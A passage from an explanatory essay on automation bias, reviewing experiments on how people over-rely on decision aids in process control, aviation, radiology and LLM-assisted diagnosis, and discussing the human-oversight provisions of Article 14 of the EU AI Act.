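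An illustrative calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that an aid is wrong once in 200 cases, and that a check takes 30 seconds and always catches the error. Checking all 200 cases takes

200 × 30 seconds = 6,000 seconds = 100 minutes

and prevents one error. Checking therefore saves time only if an error costs more than 100 minutes. A clerk who would need ten minutes to correct a mistake does better to accept the aid's answer every time. If the mistake could kill a patient, the clerk's colleague in the hospital pharmacy should check every time, although the aid is equally reliable. And if a check catches only half of the errors, perhaps because people look without seeing, an error has to cost 200 minutes before checking is worthwhile.

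The AutoCAMS standard of complete verification does not include any of these quantities. It defines what a person must open to be certain of a diagnosis, but not whether certainty is worth the time. In AutoCAMS, it may not have been. The aided students took between 21 and 29 seconds on average to order the correct repair, including any checking. After a wrong order, they lost the 60 seconds of the failed repair and the time needed for a new diagnosis. If checking took 15 seconds and an error wasted two minutes, checking saved time only if the aid was wrong in more than one case in eight.

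There are some good replies to this. The researchers had told the students to check every diagnosis, and in a real spacecraft a wrong repair would be much worse than losing two minutes. The students also couldn't have known that the aid was reliable enough to leave unchecked. An aid that is wrong once in eight cases will get 18 in a row right about 9% of the time, so a run of that length is encouraging but far from conclusive.

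The rational account also does not easily explain the students who opened all the data and missed the contradiction. They spent time checking and gained nothing, which hardly seems efficient. They might have opened the data because the instructions required it and saved mental effort by not thinking about it much, but then the checks would have been largely for show. The students' habit of skipping useful but inessential readings is much better evidence for Moray and Inagaki, since it saved time and left the essential checks in place.

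The AutoCAMS standard therefore resolves the objection about circularity but only part of the objection about unfairness. Researchers can use it to show that a person did not do what was necessary to verify a diagnosis. To show that the person should have done so, they would also need to know how often the aid fails, how serious the consequences of an error are, and what else the person could have done with the time.

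### Missing advice and wrong advice

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared the effects of missing and wrong advice in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials. Then, without warning, the aid gave one group no advice and another group wrong advice. People who received no advice took longer and were somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy far more. One might have expected the two failures to do similar damage if complacency and bias have a common cause.

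Wickens and colleagues concluded that automation bias is a more serious problem than complacency, and recommended that an aid indicate when it is less confident. Their conclusion is useful to designers, but it is weaker evidence against a shared mechanism. Someone whose aid goes silent during a diagnosis has to work out the answer alone, which forces their attention back to the raw information. Wrong advice supplies an answer, so nothing prompts them to look. The same withdrawal of attention could therefore do much more harm when the aid gives wrong advice than when it goes silent. The reported results cover accuracy, speed and workload but not what people looked at, so they cannot show whether attention differed between the groups.

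Wickens and colleagues treated missing advice as a test of complacency, but missing advice also differs from a missed alarm. When an alarm is missed, the operator may not know that there is anything to diagnose. A person who notices that advice is missing has already avoided this worst part of the problem.

A better test would change one kind of error and see whether the other changes with it. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey ran such a test with 24 people in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008). During training, some of them experienced the aid failing to raise an alarm, while the researchers only told the others that it could fail. Those who had experienced the missed alarms watched the system more closely and made fewer omission errors, but they didn't check the aid's diagnoses more carefully or make fewer commission errors.

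This counts against the idea that people have a single overall level of attentiveness towards an aid. It is compatible with a narrower version of the model, in which people learn separately how far to rely on an aid's alarms and on its diagnoses. Withdrawn attention could then explain both kinds of error, even though learning to avoid one does not help people avoid the other. But Bahner and colleagues had only 24 participants, so they could easily have missed a modest effect on commission errors.

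## Why do expertise and training do so little?

Parasuraman and Manzey wrote in the abstract of their 2010 review that practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Yet the body of the review describes a kind of training that made people check an aid more carefully. These statements are easier to reconcile if we separate four things "training" can mean: skill at the underlying task, practice with the automated system, warnings that people rely on such systems too much, and experience of seeing this particular system fail. The discouraging results come mostly from studies of practice and warnings, and the encouraging ones mostly from studies in which people saw the automation fail.

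### Skill and practice

In 1998 Indramani Singh and colleagues compared pilots with nonpilots on the kind of simulated flight task that Parasuraman's group had used to demonstrate complacency. The pilots were complacent too, but they detected more of the automation's failures than the nonpilots did. They probably did better because pilots need less attention to keep an aircraft steady, which leaves more for the gauges. Pilots may also recognise an abnormal reading sooner. But neither advantage gives them a reason to check a gauge that the automation has been monitoring successfully.

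In 2001 Singh and colleagues found that practising the task for up to 60 minutes made no difference to complacency. Professional operators accumulate thousands of hours, so this result mainly concerns beginners. It is also unclear whether longer practice would reduce complacency or increase it. Manual tasks get easier with time, which frees attention, but the longer operators use a reliable system, the more often they may have skipped a check without harm.

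Students in the AutoCAMS experiments had much more preparation. Reichenbach and colleagues trained them for about four hours to diagnose faults by hand, then admitted only those who passed a 45-minute test. Some who passed still accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis. All the students had the same training, so the experiment doesn't show how many more would have accepted it with less training.

### Warnings, crews and accountability

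The easiest remedy is to tell people that an aid can be wrong. Skitka gave this warning to all the aided students in her flight experiment and checked afterwards whether they had understood it. All of them remembered that the gauges were accurate, and only three of 40 said that the aid was completely reliable. They had understood the warning, but they had still followed about two-thirds of the aid's wrong instructions. Because every aided student was warned, we can't tell how many errors the warning prevented.

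In a follow-up experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues varied the instructions and tested whether a second person would help. Pairs of students made as many omission and commission errors as students working alone. Explicit training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. In 2001 Mosier and colleagues reported a similar study of 48 professional pilots, in which neither the training nor on-screen prompts to verify the automation's information made a significant difference. Two-person crews did no better than single pilots. After a false engine fire warning, some crews shared a false memory of seeing other signs of a fire.

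The failure of the second person is more surprising than it may look. In Skitka's earlier experiment, a student working with the aid missed about 41% of the events it did not announce. If two such students checked independently, both would miss the same event only

0.41 × 0.41 ≈ 0.17,

or 17% of the time. To do no better than one person, they must have been neglecting the same things at the same moments. Both may have been waiting for the same aid to prompt them, or each may have assumed that the other was watching.

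These null results do not show that warnings are useless. Suppose that half of unwarned pilots make a particular error and that a briefing cuts this to 30%. An experiment with 24 pilots in each group would detect that improvement, at the usual level of statistical significance, only about three times in ten. If the briefing cut errors to 10%, the same experiment would detect the improvement roughly nine times in ten. Pilots who fly as a crew produce a joint result, so there are fewer independent observations, although scoring several events per flight recovers some precision. A null result from a study of this size therefore suggests that a briefing does not nearly eliminate errors, but the study could easily miss a smaller benefit that an airline would still want. Among the students, training did reduce one of the two kinds of error.

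Accountability had a clearer effect, at least among students. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, and these students made fewer omission and commission errors. The earlier study of about two dozen professional pilots had found no such effect, perhaps because pilots are already answerable for the aircraft and an experimenter's reminder adds little. The effect probably also depends on what people are accountable for. Operators who must justify wrong decisions have a reason to check the aid's answer, but having to justify slow responses gives them a reason to accept it quickly.

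### Seeing the automation fail

In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tried a different kind of training with 24 people using AutoCAMS. Some participants saw the aid make a few wrong diagnoses while they were learning to use it, and others were only told that it could be wrong. The first group checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. Manzey and colleagues report that five of the 24 participants (21%) later accepted a wrong diagnosis, generally without having verified it properly.

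In the companion experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, experiencing missed alarms did not make participants better at checking diagnoses, and three-quarters of all participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Training of this kind is therefore harder to design than it sounds, because trainers can only rehearse failures that someone has thought of.

In the larger AutoCAMS experiment, Reichenbach and colleagues told two groups of students always to cross-check the aid's diagnosis, and gave both a short practice run in which the aid was always right. Two of 44 students erred after seeing an early failure, compared with nine of 44 who had not seen one, which shows that experiencing a failure can reduce errors more than a warning alone.

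This is the best evidence in the set, but one more error among the students who had seen a failure would have put the difference in errors just outside conventional statistical significance. The lasting difference in how much the two groups checked is stronger evidence.

How long the benefit lasts is less clear, and this matters because an operator may go years between failures. In the group that had seen a failure, both errors came after 20 correct diagnoses and none came after five. Two people are far too few to establish that the benefit was wearing off, and the checking records show no sign of it.

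### Why knowing about the danger is not enough

Parasuraman and Manzey's model may explain why these remedies differ so much. Learning about automation bias does not give a pilot more attention, and the other tasks in the cockpit still need some of it. A pilot warned that the aid sometimes fails also does not know when it will. The aid will probably be right the next hundred times, so learned carelessness works against the general knowledge that it can fail.

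Seeing a failure counteracts that habit and may also teach the person where the contradictory information appears. Accountability for accuracy also makes errors more consequential, because the person has to explain them to someone. Skill instead reduces how much attention the other tasks require.

The explanation is plausible, but it was largely fitted to results that were already known, and it fits one of them badly. If knowledge alone cannot change behaviour, training about bias should not have reduced the students' commission errors. Perhaps seeing an instruction on the screen can remind a person of the warning to be suspicious of instructions. When an aid gives no instruction, there is no such reminder, which might be why omission errors did not fall.

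AHRQ, the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, now raises the same concern about clinicians who work with highly reliable AI.

### Experienced radiologists

Radiology is a good field for testing the effect of experience, because researchers can show the same kinds of images to readers with very different amounts of it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI system but the researchers had written themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

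| Readers' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced readers averaged more than 15 years in practice, according to the Radiological Society of North America. When the suggestion was wrong, they were misled less often than the others but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. With a correct suggestion, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that looked only at routine results would have little idea which readers could catch an error.

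The figures do not measure how much harm wrong advice did compared with no advice, because the gap between the two columns combines the help from correct suggestions with the damage from wrong ones. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no real consequences. Radiologists might be more careful with real patients, or less careful with a system that was nearly always right.

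Other results suggest that expertise sometimes protects people much better. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at scans of blood vessels in the brain, with and without AI marks. When the AI had wrongly marked a scan, inexperienced readers rated it as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks but in only seven of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Expertise may have helped more here than with suggested BI-RADS ratings because a mark on an artery points to a place the reader can inspect, whereas a suggested rating already contains the judgement the reader is supposed to make. With so few readers, the difference could also be due to chance.

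*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) also found a strong protective effect of training level among 20 radiology residents. The odds of being swayed were about eleven times lower at the higher level (odds ratio 0.09). However, the residents read written descriptions instead of images, and an effect this large from 20 people is likely to shrink in a bigger study.

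Qualified readers can also miss more cancers when the AI marks nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. This result resembles that of the 2004 study of an older mammography aid, but here the same people read under both conditions, so differences between groups of readers cannot explain the drop.

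Using the automation may also weaken expertise. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began routinely using an AI detection tool. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 unassisted procedures before the change and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without random assignment, so a change in the patients could explain the drop. But if the finding is confirmed, hospitals cannot assume that their staff's skill will remain as strong a protection against the tool's errors.

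### Physicians trained in AI

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had learned about AI's weaknesses. The physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

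Physicians who received the error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed set averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Physicians given the flawed set also put the right diagnosis first less often, 76.1% of the time against 90.5%. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician only about 70% of the participants did so. The effect on physicians who read the flawed advice may therefore have been larger than the average effect.

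Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show how the physicians would have done on their own. It does show that these physicians were still vulnerable after 20 hours of training.

In their response to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised the more basic objection that any wrong information might have lowered the physicians' scores, whether it came from a computer, a colleague or a textbook. There is evidence for this in *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), in which physicians received diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Sánchez reports that wrong advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under either label.

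The objection is a strong argument against calling the result automation bias, because the trial scored the physicians' answers without establishing what information they had searched for themselves. With only six cases, the physicians also had little opportunity to become careless through experience with the aid, although they may have arrived with confidence gained elsewhere. To settle the matter, researchers would need to show another group the same errors under a colleague's name, include a group that received no advice, and record what everyone looked up. The objection matters less to a hospital, because a patient whose doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis is no better off if a colleague's mistake would have been equally persuasive.

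The same research group later tried to help physicians while they were making decisions. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

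This is encouraging, and it fits the idea that people need a reason to check a particular answer more than they need a general warning. But Qazi and colleagues derived the ratings from three other language models, so the traffic light is itself an automated aid, and physicians may have done better by relying on it. If the other models shared ChatGPT's mistake, the light could reassure a physician who would otherwise have been suspicious.

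Training should also be judged by what people do with good advice. In a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. A course that taught physicians to distrust everything would look successful in a test with planted errors, but it would make them even less likely to use good advice. The people who most need help may also be least able to tell good advice from bad. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, found that medical students gained most from AI where their own diagnoses were weakest, but did not appear to reliably distinguish its helpful influence from its harmful one.

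### Awareness as a legal safeguard

European law relies partly on making people aware of automation bias, the remedy with the weakest experimental support. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Providers must supply these systems in a way that lets overseers "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the systems too much, which the article calls automation bias. Under the original Act, this duty would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duty, until December 2027 at the latest for systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring.

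Besides awareness, the article requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. These requirements are more promising than awareness, because someone who can see why a recommendation is wrong and has the power to reject it needs less self-discipline to do so. But the article does not mention workload. In the 1993 experiments, participants caught nearly all the failures when their workload was light and missed most of them when it was heavy.

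In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues (2024) examined Article 14 of the EU AI Act. They argued that effective overseers need four things: enough power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Awareness of automation bias might support self-control, but it cannot provide the other three. Their analysis also covers the system's design and the overseer's working conditions. For example, an employer could brief every overseer about bias but give them only a minute per case and no access to the underlying records.

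Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The crew experiments cast doubt on whether a second person helps when both are watching the same aid, so it matters a good deal that the checks are separate. Two officers could catch more errors if each compared the photographs before learning the system's answer or the other officer's than if they confirmed a match on a shared screen.
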